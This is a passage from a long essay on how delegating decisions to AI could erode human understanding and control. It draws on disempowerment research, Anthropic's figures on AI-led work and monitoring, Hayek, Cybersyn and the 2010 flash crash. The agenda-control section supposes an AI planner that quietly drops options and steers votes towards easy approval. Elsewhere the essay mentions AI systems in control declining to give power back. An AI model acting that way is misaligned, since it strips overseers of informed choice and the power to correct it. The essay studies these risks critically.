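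*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a good decision requires both general knowledge shared by a community and particular knowledge of the decision-maker's own situation. People who make an effort to learn help themselves and add to the shared knowledge. AI agents that supply good answers weaken the incentive to make that effort, so each person gains from using them while the community's general knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, a research centre on inequality and work, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better answers. The stock of general knowledge also has a tipping point, since it needs constant human effort to maintain.

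The surprising result that better AI can do more harm depends on the assumption that only human learning maintains general knowledge. If AI systems could add to that knowledge in a form people could use, the harm might be smaller. But the model includes a benefit of human learning that the ministry's accountants would have missed. When a planner learned how hospitals work, she also maintained knowledge that her colleagues, her successors and a member of parliament could use.

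### Losing influence without becoming poor

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but make a shrinking share of the decisions. They might live on shares in AI companies, government payments or a universal basic income while AI systems direct most investment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though measured economic output is high, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or companies find it more profitable to supply machines than to grow food.

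Absolute disempowerment also requires that somebody own or control the AI systems that outbid people, and that governments fail to tax them or to reserve land and energy for human use. Relative disempowerment requires much less, and it could be hard to notice because the usual economic statistics might look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a time as machines take over tasks, then collapse before the machines have taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore not be good evidence that people were keeping their influence, or even that wages would stay high.

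Kulveit and colleagues take their example of relative disempowerment in culture from the present. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, and in some ways their cultures are more expressive than ever, yet those cultures have little influence in the states that surround them. The researchers say a similar future for human culture in general is not obviously bad in itself, though it would leave people less able to steer what happens next. They are more worried about the economy, where they call the loss enormous even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen.

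A country could delegate a great deal and still avoid this. If a parliament is funded by taxes on AI companies but its members understand the budget and can change it, people have kept their influence even though they have lost their jobs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people might still have effective rights to decide, other systems or staff to turn to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. The health ministry could have gone back in its third year by rehiring its planners, but by the tenth year it would have had to train new ones, and nobody was left to teach them.

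### Counting who can settle a decision

A gradual loss is hard to stop if nobody can tell how far it has gone. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American policy institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make it measurable with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They start from decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power if any member left. They propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who or what those members are.

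Suppose a board of five people approves the hospital plan by majority vote. Any three members can decide the vote, so the board has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five. Now suppose members retire one by one and the ministry gives each empty seat to an AI system.

| AI seats | Human seats | Minimal coalitions with only people | With people and AI | With only AI |
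|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, people can still win any vote, but only if all three of them agree. With three AI seats, the two remaining people cannot win a vote without a machine's support, while the machines can win without them. The number of possible three-person coalitions falls most when the first AI system joins, from ten to four, although most people would probably say at that point that little had changed. The minimum size of a winning coalition stays at three throughout, so it does not reflect this loss.

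Two AI seats may give the machines more power than the table suggests, because two copies of the same model will probably vote the same way. Suppose they always do, and each of the three people is equally likely to vote for or against a plan. The people can vote in eight equally likely patterns, and the AI side loses only when all three people oppose it. In six of the eight patterns the people disagree, so the two AI votes settle the outcome, whereas any one person's vote settles it in only two. Real board members don't vote at random, but hospital boards often split.

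Moon and Boudreaux distinguish AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems are given seats, from human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. The board might let two members go without replacing them because software now handles the financial checks. Any two of the remaining three could then settle a decision, which makes three minimal coalitions of two. If two more people left, the last member would decide alone. The coalitions shrink even though every member is human, so a rule that only people may vote would not prevent it.

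According to Moon and Boudreaux, the process ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Taken literally, this description fits more than rule by machines. A dictator is a coalition of one. A five-person board that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, the whole board, and its members are not disempowered. Whether the end state is bad depends on who belongs to the coalition and how far its powers extend. A coalition that can settle every choice can also decide whether to admit anyone else, and nobody outside it can reopen the question. A hospital board has much less power, because parliament can abolish it.

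In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gave more practical reasons why people might be unable to reverse the loss. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected institutions at once would be costly and complicated. The last two reasons could apply well before the end state. A parliament might have the legal right to abolish the planning system and still keep it because the hospitals could not open the next day without it.

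### Choosing which plans reach the board

In the third way of losing control in Moon and Boudreaux's model, AI agenda control, humans still cast every vote, but AI systems shape which options reach them. Suppose the board again has five human members and the planning system only prepares the papers. The system evaluates thousands of plans and presents three. One of the plans it drops would have kept the town's maternity ward open from November to March, when the road floods. All five members might have preferred that plan, but they vote unanimously for one of the three presented. As Boudreaux put it in the RAND interview, options that the AI excludes "are just not there anymore", so people would not know what they had missed.

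The coalition count can capture this if it covers all the plans the board might have wanted as well as those it saw. The winter plan would need votes from three board members and a proposal from the AI planning system, so each of the ten minimal coalitions for it consists of three members and the AI system. If any board member can propose a plan, the AI system is no longer needed and the coalitions go back to three people each. The right to propose a plan may thus matter as much to the board as the right to vote on one, provided that someone on the board can draw up a plan worth proposing.

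A system could steer the board even if it hid nothing, by setting the order of voting. Suppose two members rank three plans A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. If members always vote for the plan they prefer, A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The result then depends on which pair the board votes on first. If it chooses between B and C and puts the winner against A, it ends up with A. If it starts with A and B, it ends up with C, and if it starts with C and A, it ends up with B.

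Clerks and committee chairs have had this power for centuries. But a clerk who wanted to steer the board would need to know how each member was likely to vote, and colleagues might notice what she was doing. A system that predicts people's preferences well would have better information than the clerk, and it could steer the board without intending to. If its developers rewarded it when boards approved plans quickly, it could learn to put forward whatever passed with the least argument.

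The coalition measures still don't capture what happened to the minister. She alone has the power to approve the hospital plan, so the only minimal coalition is one person, both before the planning system arrives and ten years after. Boudreaux suggests watching other trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. These would have shown some of the change at the ministry, where amendments to the system's plans became rarer. However, overrides might fall because officials had stopped thinking, or because the system had improved and officials rightly agreed with it more often. One way to tell would be to mix a few deliberately bad plans in with the real ones and see whether officials caught them.

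### What Anthropic delegates to Claude

The best measurements of delegation so far come from Anthropic's study of its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research and development its Claude models do. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude leading the work, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

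Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate work AI produced is risky. The exact share is uncertain, but a rise from under 1% to about a quarter in six months is too large to be only an artefact of the method, unless the method changed.

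People also supervise this work mostly through other machines. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, and blocked about 21,000 (one in 47,000) of the more than one billion decisions that the company analysed that month. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 records a week for more automated checking. People looked at about 50 of the most serious cases each week. That may be a sensible use of their time if the monitors are good, but people can judge the monitors only by the cases that reach them and by any separate tests they run.

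The 26% figure measures who does the work, not who decides. At AL4 a person still chooses the task and can reject the result. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work for each instruction when the person knew more about the subject. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that expertise makes delegation more productive and so remains worth having. But the sessions ended in April 2026, and the division between what and how isn't fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research when the researcher had to choose the next step, which is partly a decision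 about what to do. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The public therefore depends partly on a summary of evidence it cannot see. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

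Anthropic is probably an extreme case. It builds the systems it uses, its staff are unusually willing to rely on them, and it competes with companies that do the same. Its research also differs from the public decisions the health ministry makes. The case shows how quickly delegation can happen where little slows it down, but not what would happen in a ministry or a court.

### Whether institutions will slow it down

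In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than the technology and will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor likened AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes but are still "normal" technologies in their sense.

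Kapoor and colleagues place this view on a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously and the obstacles lightly, and so, according to Kapoor and colleagues, do some of the industry's strongest critics. Others concentrate on the obstacles and want technology to fit existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously. They started a research organisation, STABL, to work from that position, and they want to reform institutions as well as rely on them.

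They also doubt that AI is equally good at all kinds of work. AI systems have made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as writing proofs that a program can check. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on long, open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Planning a country's hospitals is also open-ended, so on this view machines should take longer to do it well.

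However, a ministry might still hand over an open-ended task if it only checks the parts that are easy to verify. The invented ministry had figures for waiting times and deaths, but none for whether the town had a fair say or whether the plan could be changed later. An institution that judges its decisions mainly by a few numbers could lose its human judgement sooner than Kapoor and colleagues' view suggests, even if the machine is good at only part of the task.

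The two views conflict less than they first appear to. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process that needs no sudden leap in AI's abilities, so slow institutions might only delay it. Kapoor and colleagues don't say that institutions will always keep people in charge. They criticise people who protect the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. They also ask whether testing drugs by computer simulation could shorten the wait for new medicines. That might save many lives, but depending on how it was done, it could also remove some of the points at which a doctor or regulator judges the evidence.

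They do disagree about whether institutions that keep people in their decisions can last. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people who resist the pressure will lose out to people who do not. If so, insurers or hospital groups that must have a person decide each claim or treatment should lose customers and funding to similar organisations without that rule, and governments should come under growing pressure to repeal it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, such rules should often survive, and organisations should find ways to work well under them. Researchers could test this by comparing countries or American states that adopt different rules, though this would take years, and the places that chose strict rules might differ in other ways.

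Better evidence on open-ended work should come sooner. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with improved models. If reviewers start to accept the agents' papers, one of the main reasons for expecting slow change will be gone. Anthropic intends to keep publishing its measurements, and it would be informative if the share of work that Claude leads stopped rising once the remaining work was mostly choosing what to study. Figures on training would help test anticipatory disinvestment, the prediction that universities and employers will cut places for planners, analysts and similar staff before machines can do those jobs well.

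The pace of change alone does not determine whether people could take decisions back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which would mean keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. Slow change would give the country time to reconsider, but that time would be of little use if the health ministry's planners could no longer draw up a plan of their own after five years.

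## Whether anyone understood the economy before machines ran it

The old health planners could explain how their country chose where to put its hospitals, but nobody has ever been able to explain in the same way why a whole economy produces as much bread, steel or insurance as it does. Most people in rich countries still find food in the shops. This suggests an objection to much of the worry about machines. If people have always lived with an allocation of goods that no one understood, they lose nothing when a machine allocates goods in ways no one understands.

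### Prices and the knowledge nobody holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic argument that nobody understands an economy and nobody needs to. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, but no mind does. Much of the relevant knowledge is what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle this week. The people on the spot have this knowledge, it changes constantly, and statisticians lose it when they combine unlike things into a total.

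In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, and the price rises. A can manufacturer who has heard nothing about the cause uses less tin or switches to another material. The price of that material then rises too, and its other users start to economise. Soon thousands of people are saving tin, but only a handful know why, and the rest don't need to know. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches a few dials.

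Hayek admitted that people guided by prices usually do not know why they do what they do, and he counted this as a strength. He quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances when people can do more of the important things "without thinking about them". On this view, a minister who signs a hospital plan she cannot explain is doing what shoppers and manufacturers have always done.

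But the can maker understands a good deal. He knows how thin he can make a can before it splits and which customers would accept a different metal. He can say that cheaper tin would have changed his decision, and he can decide differently tomorrow. The minister can do none of this. Hayek's argument depends on people like the can maker, because prices carry useful information only if the people who respond to them know their own business. Since everyone plans, Hayek thought the dispute about planning was over whether one authority should do it or many separate people.

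### Solving for the price of tin

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, defended central planning against this school of thought for nearly thirty years. In the 1930s he argued that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand.

Suppose a planner sets the price of tin. At a price of p pounds, people want 100 − 2p tonnes and mines offer 3p tonnes. At £10 people want 80 tonnes and the mines offer 30, so she raises the price. At £20 both amounts are 60 tonnes, so she stops. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Oskar Lange called this procedure out of date because a computer can solve 100 − 2p = 3p directly, and can do the same for a large set of equations covering many goods. He regarded the market as a pre-electronic computing device, and not a very good one, because it is slow,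 sometimes overshoots, and makes some people richer and others poorer with every change of price.

Oskar Lange was answering the claim, which he attributed to the economists Hayek and Lionel Robbins, that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. Computers have largely refuted that claim. But by 1945 Hayek was arguing instead that solving the equations was "emphatically not" the problem, because nobody has the numbers to put in them. In the example, someone has to find out that people want 100 − 2p tonnes of tin. In a market, people reveal this a little at a time by buying or not buying. Lange partly conceded this, since he kept a market for consumer goods and thought it would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He also accepted that some economic problems might be too large for any computer.

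Oskar Lange's argument about investment was stronger. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, and a large investment changes those conditions. Hardly anyone wants a television set until there is a television industry. For long-term plans he therefore recommended choosing an aim, such as the greatest growth in national income, and having a computer work out the "shadow prices" for that aim. In the earlier example of a district dividing £4 million and 60 staff between clinics and ambulance stations, the multipliers that proved the plan best are shadow prices. Another £1 million would save one more life a year, and so would another ten staff. The computer can calculate these prices without any buying or selling, but it cannot choose the aim. Lange left that to economic policy, and did not discuss whether citizens would be able to understand the policy or dispute it.

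### Project Cybersyn

Chile came closer than most countries to trying out computers to manage an economy. After Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970, his socialist government took over all the major mining firms and dozens of other companies within about a year, and struggled to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. The result was Project Cybersyn. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reconstructs the project's history from documents and the recollections of people who worked on it.

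Cybersyn measured rather little. According to Medina, engineers visited each factory and picked about five indicators, such as the energy and raw materials it used. They also tracked absenteeism, which they treated as a sign of "social unease". Each factory sent its figures once a day by telex, a network for typed messages. One mainframe computer compared them with the normal range and looked for trends.

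The computer could issue warnings, but it did not set prices or production targets. A warning was meant to go first to the factory's government-appointed manager, who had a fixed time to solve the problem in his own way before the software's operators told the committee for his industry. If the committee also failed, the matter was to go to the agency's management. Beer called setting the manager's time limit "designing freedom". But the engineer who led the Chilean programming team recalled that, in practice, his office sent the results straight to the agency without telling the managers.

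Beer gave people a large part in the design. In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina quotes his instruction that the operations room was to be a machine made up of people and equipment. The room had seven chairs facing inward, with large buttons instead of keyboards so that officials and workers who could not type could use it. He also wanted workers to build the models of their own factories, because he thought nobody knew a plant better than "the man whose life is spent working in it". Hayek, who opposed the Chilean government's socialism, had made much the same point about the man on the spot.

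Little of this happened. Medina reports that engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers, and that most workers never knew the system existed. The operations room was a prototype that never went into service, and the economic simulator remained an experiment. The telex network did work. When about 40,000 truck drivers went on strike in October 1972, the government used it to send about 2,000 messages a day about fuel, blocked roads and shortages, and kept essential goods moving with about 200 trucks with loyal drivers. Afterwards, the government received daily production reports based on data a few days old, whereas officials had previously waited six months.

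This is some evidence against Hayek, because a central office collected local knowledge quickly enough to use it. But that knowledge came in messages between people who understood their own roads and warehouses, and the effort lasted only for one emergency. Flores himself concluded that Cybersyn could not deal with inflation, the lack of foreign credit or hoarding. A military coup ended both the government and the project in September 1973, so nobody learned whether a finished system would have planned well.

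Beer also worried about officials taking his tools without the rest of his approach, and wrote that the tools might then become "instruments of oppression". The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. The same computer can run a system that warns a factory's own manager first or one that sends warnings straight to the capital.

### Markets, bureaucracies and machine planners

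Richard Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, treats all three as inventions for handling more information than one mind can. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and looks for patterns in them. People therefore complained that markets and government offices were opaque and lacked common sense before they said the same of software. If Danzig is right, people who object to machine planners on these grounds should explain why they put up with markets and bureaucracies. The table compares the three on four questions. Its last column describes a planner like the health ministry's in its tenth year, which is only one way to build a machine planner.

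| | Markets | Bureaucracies | Machine planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the knowledge? | Buyers and sellers, each a small part | Officials and their files | The system and its data |
| Who can object? | Anyone with the money to go elsewhere | People who appeal, complain to a representative or go to the press | Whoever can produce grounds the operators accept |
| Can people reverse it? | Single purchases often, the overall result rarely | Yes, though often slowly | Only while someone can still do the work |
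| Does it still need people? | Yes, as customers and producers | Yes, at every desk | Mostly as sources of data |

The entries for markets and bureaucracies make both look better than they are. A person with no money has no influence in a market, however well she understands it. Someone waiting for a visa may find a government office as baffling as any algorithm, and Danzig mentions immigration and security clearances as cases of this kind. Most people never had much influence over what a ministry planned either, but there was an official who could explain a decision, and colleagues who might think it wrong.

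Objecting also requires a way to give reasons, not just a channel for complaints. Beer planned to put meters in a sample of Chilean homes so that viewers could show whether they liked political speeches on television as they watched. A government with these meters would have known quickly that people disliked a policy, and it could have responded by changing the speech. But it would not have learned why they disliked the policy, as an official does from reading an angry letter.

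The systems also get their information in different ways. In Danzig's terms, markets seduce, bureaucracies command and machines scavenge. When a seller offers a discount or a tax office demands a return, people know they are supplying information and can sometimes refuse. A machine that collects records people created for other purposes may need neither their consent nor their attention. This gives institutions less reason to keep people willing to cooperate.

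Danzig observes that people once found markets and bureaucracies artificial and alienating too, and that this feeling faded. He expects the same with machines. He may well be right, but people also get used to real losses, so a complaint can fade without having been mistaken. To keep control of intelligent machines, he proposes treating them like junior officials, with probation, supervision and regular audits. That seems sensible as long as the people supervising them know the job.

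He also argues that how much opacity matters depends on a person's position. Hayek's can maker does not need to know why tin is expensive, but a regulator responsible for the tin market might need to know within hours.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

American regulators were in that position on 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of leading US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). No economic news explained the movement. At the worst moment, nearly $1 trillion of market value had vanished (UC Santa Cruz, 2016).

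The official account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate futures and shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. Markets were already nervous when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

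If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how traders with very fast computers were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to each other. If their trading pushed the total to 50,000, the program would try to sell 4,500, even though no more people wanted to own them. It sold about 35,000 in thirteen minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who usually stand between buyers and sellers never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not absorb a sale of this size for long.

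By 2:45 fewer than 1,050 offers to buy remained on the exchange's books, under 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Shares took longer to recover because many trading firms' safety limits had stopped their systems from buying, which was prudent for each firm but left the market with fewer buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

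People could undo part of the damage before they understood the crash. That same day the exchanges agreed to cancel the trades that were at least 60% off, which affected 286 securities, according to the SEC. The rule was crude, since someone who had sold at half price was stuck with the loss, but applying it did not require knowing what had caused the crash. Reversing a bad share trade is easy because the exchange has a record of both sides, but no one can reverse the harm done by a winter without a maternity ward.

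Regulators took almost five months to publish their full findings on the crash of 6 May 2010, which had lasted about half an hour. Five days after the crash, Bart Chilton, who sat on the futures commission, said in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* (2010) that "We don't know" was not an acceptable answer from regulators. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton summarized that there was "no one culprit".

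The cause of the crash remained in dispute. In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with manipulating prices by placing orders he did not mean to carry out, and alleged that this had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. In a later plea agreement, Sarao admitted to illicit gains of at least $12.8 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Yet the study by Aldrich and colleagues, one of whom had been an SEC commissioner, examined the trades millisecond by millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, as Fortune (2016) reported. Researchers also disagreed about what kind of orders the mutual fund's program had placed.

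The crash partly supports the objection, because regulators could not make sense of a market of fairly simple programs, with no AI planner in charge, for months. Investigators could still say what might have made a difference, such as a limit on the price at which the fund's program would sell, because the program followed a rule short enough to write in a sentence and there was a record of who had traded with whom. If the fund had used a large neural network, they would have had the same record of trades but no short rule to read.

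Any defence of human authority that rests on markets alone also has a gap, because prices can coordinate programs as well as people. If AI agents did nearly all the buying and selling, the economy would still have prices, decentralised decisions and no central planner. Hayek's argument might therefore apply to it perfectly, but people would have hardly any part in the decisions.

### Whether AI makes central planning work

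Hayek thought a central planner could never obtain knowledge of time and place, partly because such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". This is less convincing now that software can read ordinary language. If a midwife emails that the road to the next hospital floods every winter, a planning system can use this information without turning it into a statistic. A modern planner could also see purchases, deliveries and traffic as they happen, while Cybersyn had about five numbers per factory per day.

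Two difficulties remain. First, people have reasons to mislead a planner. A factory manager who expects a higher target if he reports an idle machine may keep quiet about it, whereas in a market he could earn money by renting it out. Second, some knowledge exists only because people have decisions to make. The shipper learns which vessels sail half empty because he makes his living by filling them, and if a planner took over that job, he might stop looking. Hayek said that such knowledge is usable if the decisions are left to the person who has it or "made with his active coöperation", so a planner that really consulted the shipper might do well, though it would still need him.

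The 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which good answers from AI weaken people's reasons to learn, points in the same direction. The knowledge that shrinks in the model is general knowledge shared by a community, and the model is not about central planning. Applying it to the shipper also requires assuming that people who follow instructions notice less about their own surroundings, which seems likely but is a guess. If that holds, a planner could work very well at first, using what people had learned when they made their own decisions, and then slowly get worse as that knowledge went out of date.

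Kapoor and colleagues think AI improves faster on easily verified tasks than on open-ended ones. It is easy to verify whether a price makes supply equal demand, but deciding what a country should be producing in twenty years is open-ended, and Oskar Lange thought computers would be most useful for such long-term decisions. AI might therefore revive planning sooner for setting prices, which markets already do fairly well, than for long-term decisions, for which Lange thought markets were unsuited. This could change quickly, and a government impressed by how AI set prices might hand it the long-term decisions anyway.

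Many firms and ministries are more likely to each adopt a planning system for their own share of the economy, perhaps from a few suppliers, than a country is to adopt a single national planner. No parliament would have voted for central planning, but if most of the systems were versions of one model, they could make the same mistakes at the same time, without the variety of separate judgements that Hayek relied on.

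### Which parts of the objection stand

The objection is right that no one understood the whole economy. No economist could have listed the causes of the price of tin, and people did not need the list to live well. Citizens could never explain the economy, so machines would not take that ability from them. Kissinger's fear of societies that can no longer interpret their world needs at least this correction. Every economy in history would fail a standard that required people to understand every collective decision.

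The objection fails because people understood parts of the economy even though nobody understood the whole. The can maker understood his cans, the shipper understood his ships, and the overall result came from decisions like theirs. A machine planner can take away this partial understanding without making the whole any better understood. The loss may be greater still in public services such as hospitals, where the fair comparison is with officials who could explain the decision itself.

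People also took part in the economy, shaping the result through choices they made for their own reasons and could have made differently. The value of taking part varied greatly. It meant more to a shipowner than to a docker, and judging by Cybersyn, a government could promise workers a share in planning and still leave most of them unaware of it. People who never had much say have less to lose, though they may have been hoping for more of it.

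Suppose a farmer used to decide what to sow from what he knew of his fields and the price of wheat, and now follows a planning system's instructions, which are usually right. He never understood the world wheat market, but after some years he also can't say why the lower field is in barley. He still works the same hours on the same land, and he earns slightly more.

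## What unemployment takes from people, and what could replace it

The farmer who follows a planning system's instructions has lost something, but he still has a job. People who lose their jobs usually lose much more. Besides their pay, they may lose a reason to get up in the morning, the company of colleagues, some of their neighbours' respect, a sense of being useful, and the bargaining power that comes from doing work other people need. Money can make up for some of these losses much more easily than others.

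### What a job supplies besides a wage

The best-known account of these other losses is *Marienthal*, a study by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel of an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. The researchers used official statistics, questionnaires and case studies. The villagers had more free time than ever before, but *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers called it a "tragic gift". Without the factory's hours, the villagers' days became chaotic and they wasted their time.

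Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist, later built a theory on this. She called earning a living the manifest function of a job, because it is the reason people give for working. She thought jobs also have five latent functions, which nobody designed them to have. Jobs divide up the day and the week, bring people into regular contact with others outside the family, involve them in a shared purpose, give them status, and keep them active. Jahoda believed all five meet deep-seated needs, which hobbies and volunteering could meet in part, but seldom well enough to replace a job. Bähr et al. (2022) quote her view that unemployed people do not enjoy their leisure and become disheartened.

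The Marienthal study alone cannot prove this, because the villagers were also desperately poor and may have missed the factory's wages much more than the daily routine it gave them.

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four goods: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. The last three are close to items on Jahoda's list, but excellence, which means becoming good at something and doing it well, is not on it. A job can provide some of these goods without the others. A lonely gravedigger may know that her work is necessary but get no recognition for it, and a banker before the 2008 crash could have had skill, colleagues and prestige without contributing anything.

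Gheaus and Herzog argue that an economy is unjust if it prevents people from having certain goods that money cannot buy. These are goods that people very widely want as part of a good life and for which they would accept no substitute. Gheaus and Herzog look to paid work for these goods mainly because it takes up so much time. Someone who works full-time and looks after children has few other chances to become excellent at anything. If people worked far fewer hours, or had an income without working, they think it would matter much less whether jobs supplied these goods. Jahoda's view leaves less room for alternatives, since she thought employment supplied them better than anything else in modern societies does.

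A person can also lose one of the benefits of work while still working. The farmer has kept his income, routine and neighbours, but he no longer gets better at deciding what to sow.

### How much harm unemployment does

Paul and Moser (2009) pooled results from 237 studies that compared employed and unemployed people at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, unemployed people were about half a standard deviation (0.51) more distressed than employed people. If distress follows a bell curve in both groups, the average unemployed person is more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs. Psychological problems affected 34% of the unemployed and 16% of the employed.

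Some of this gap probably exists because distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, found preliminary evidence that unemployment makes people feel worse and that people who feel worse are more likely to become unemployed. Studies that follow the same people over time can partly separate these effects. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, pooled 38 such studies and found a gap of only 0.19 standard deviations, which would mean the average unemployed person has worse symptoms than about 58% of the employed. Symptoms eased when people found work again. Sterud and colleagues rated this evidence as low-certainty.

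Picchio and Ubaldi (2024), in *Unemployment and health*, examined 327 results from 65 articles and also found a small average effect on health. It was larger for mental health and for long spells without work, and smaller in studies that took more care to separate cause from effect. The harm therefore seems real but modest on average. But most people in these studies could hope to find another job, so the results may not apply well to a society in which hardly anyone could.

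Paul and colleagues tested Jahoda's theory by combining 106 studies that measured her functions. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more of each function employed people reported. The last column shows how strongly each function was linked to mental health after allowing for the other five.

| | Gap between employed and unemployed | Separate link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Financial situation | 0.73 | 0.20 |
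| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Daily structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Unemployed people lack status most, but money and purpose are most strongly linked to mental health. All six together account for 19% of the differences in mental health between people. These are correlations, and a depressed person may well describe her life as emptier than someone else in the same circumstances would.

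### What cash trials changed and did not

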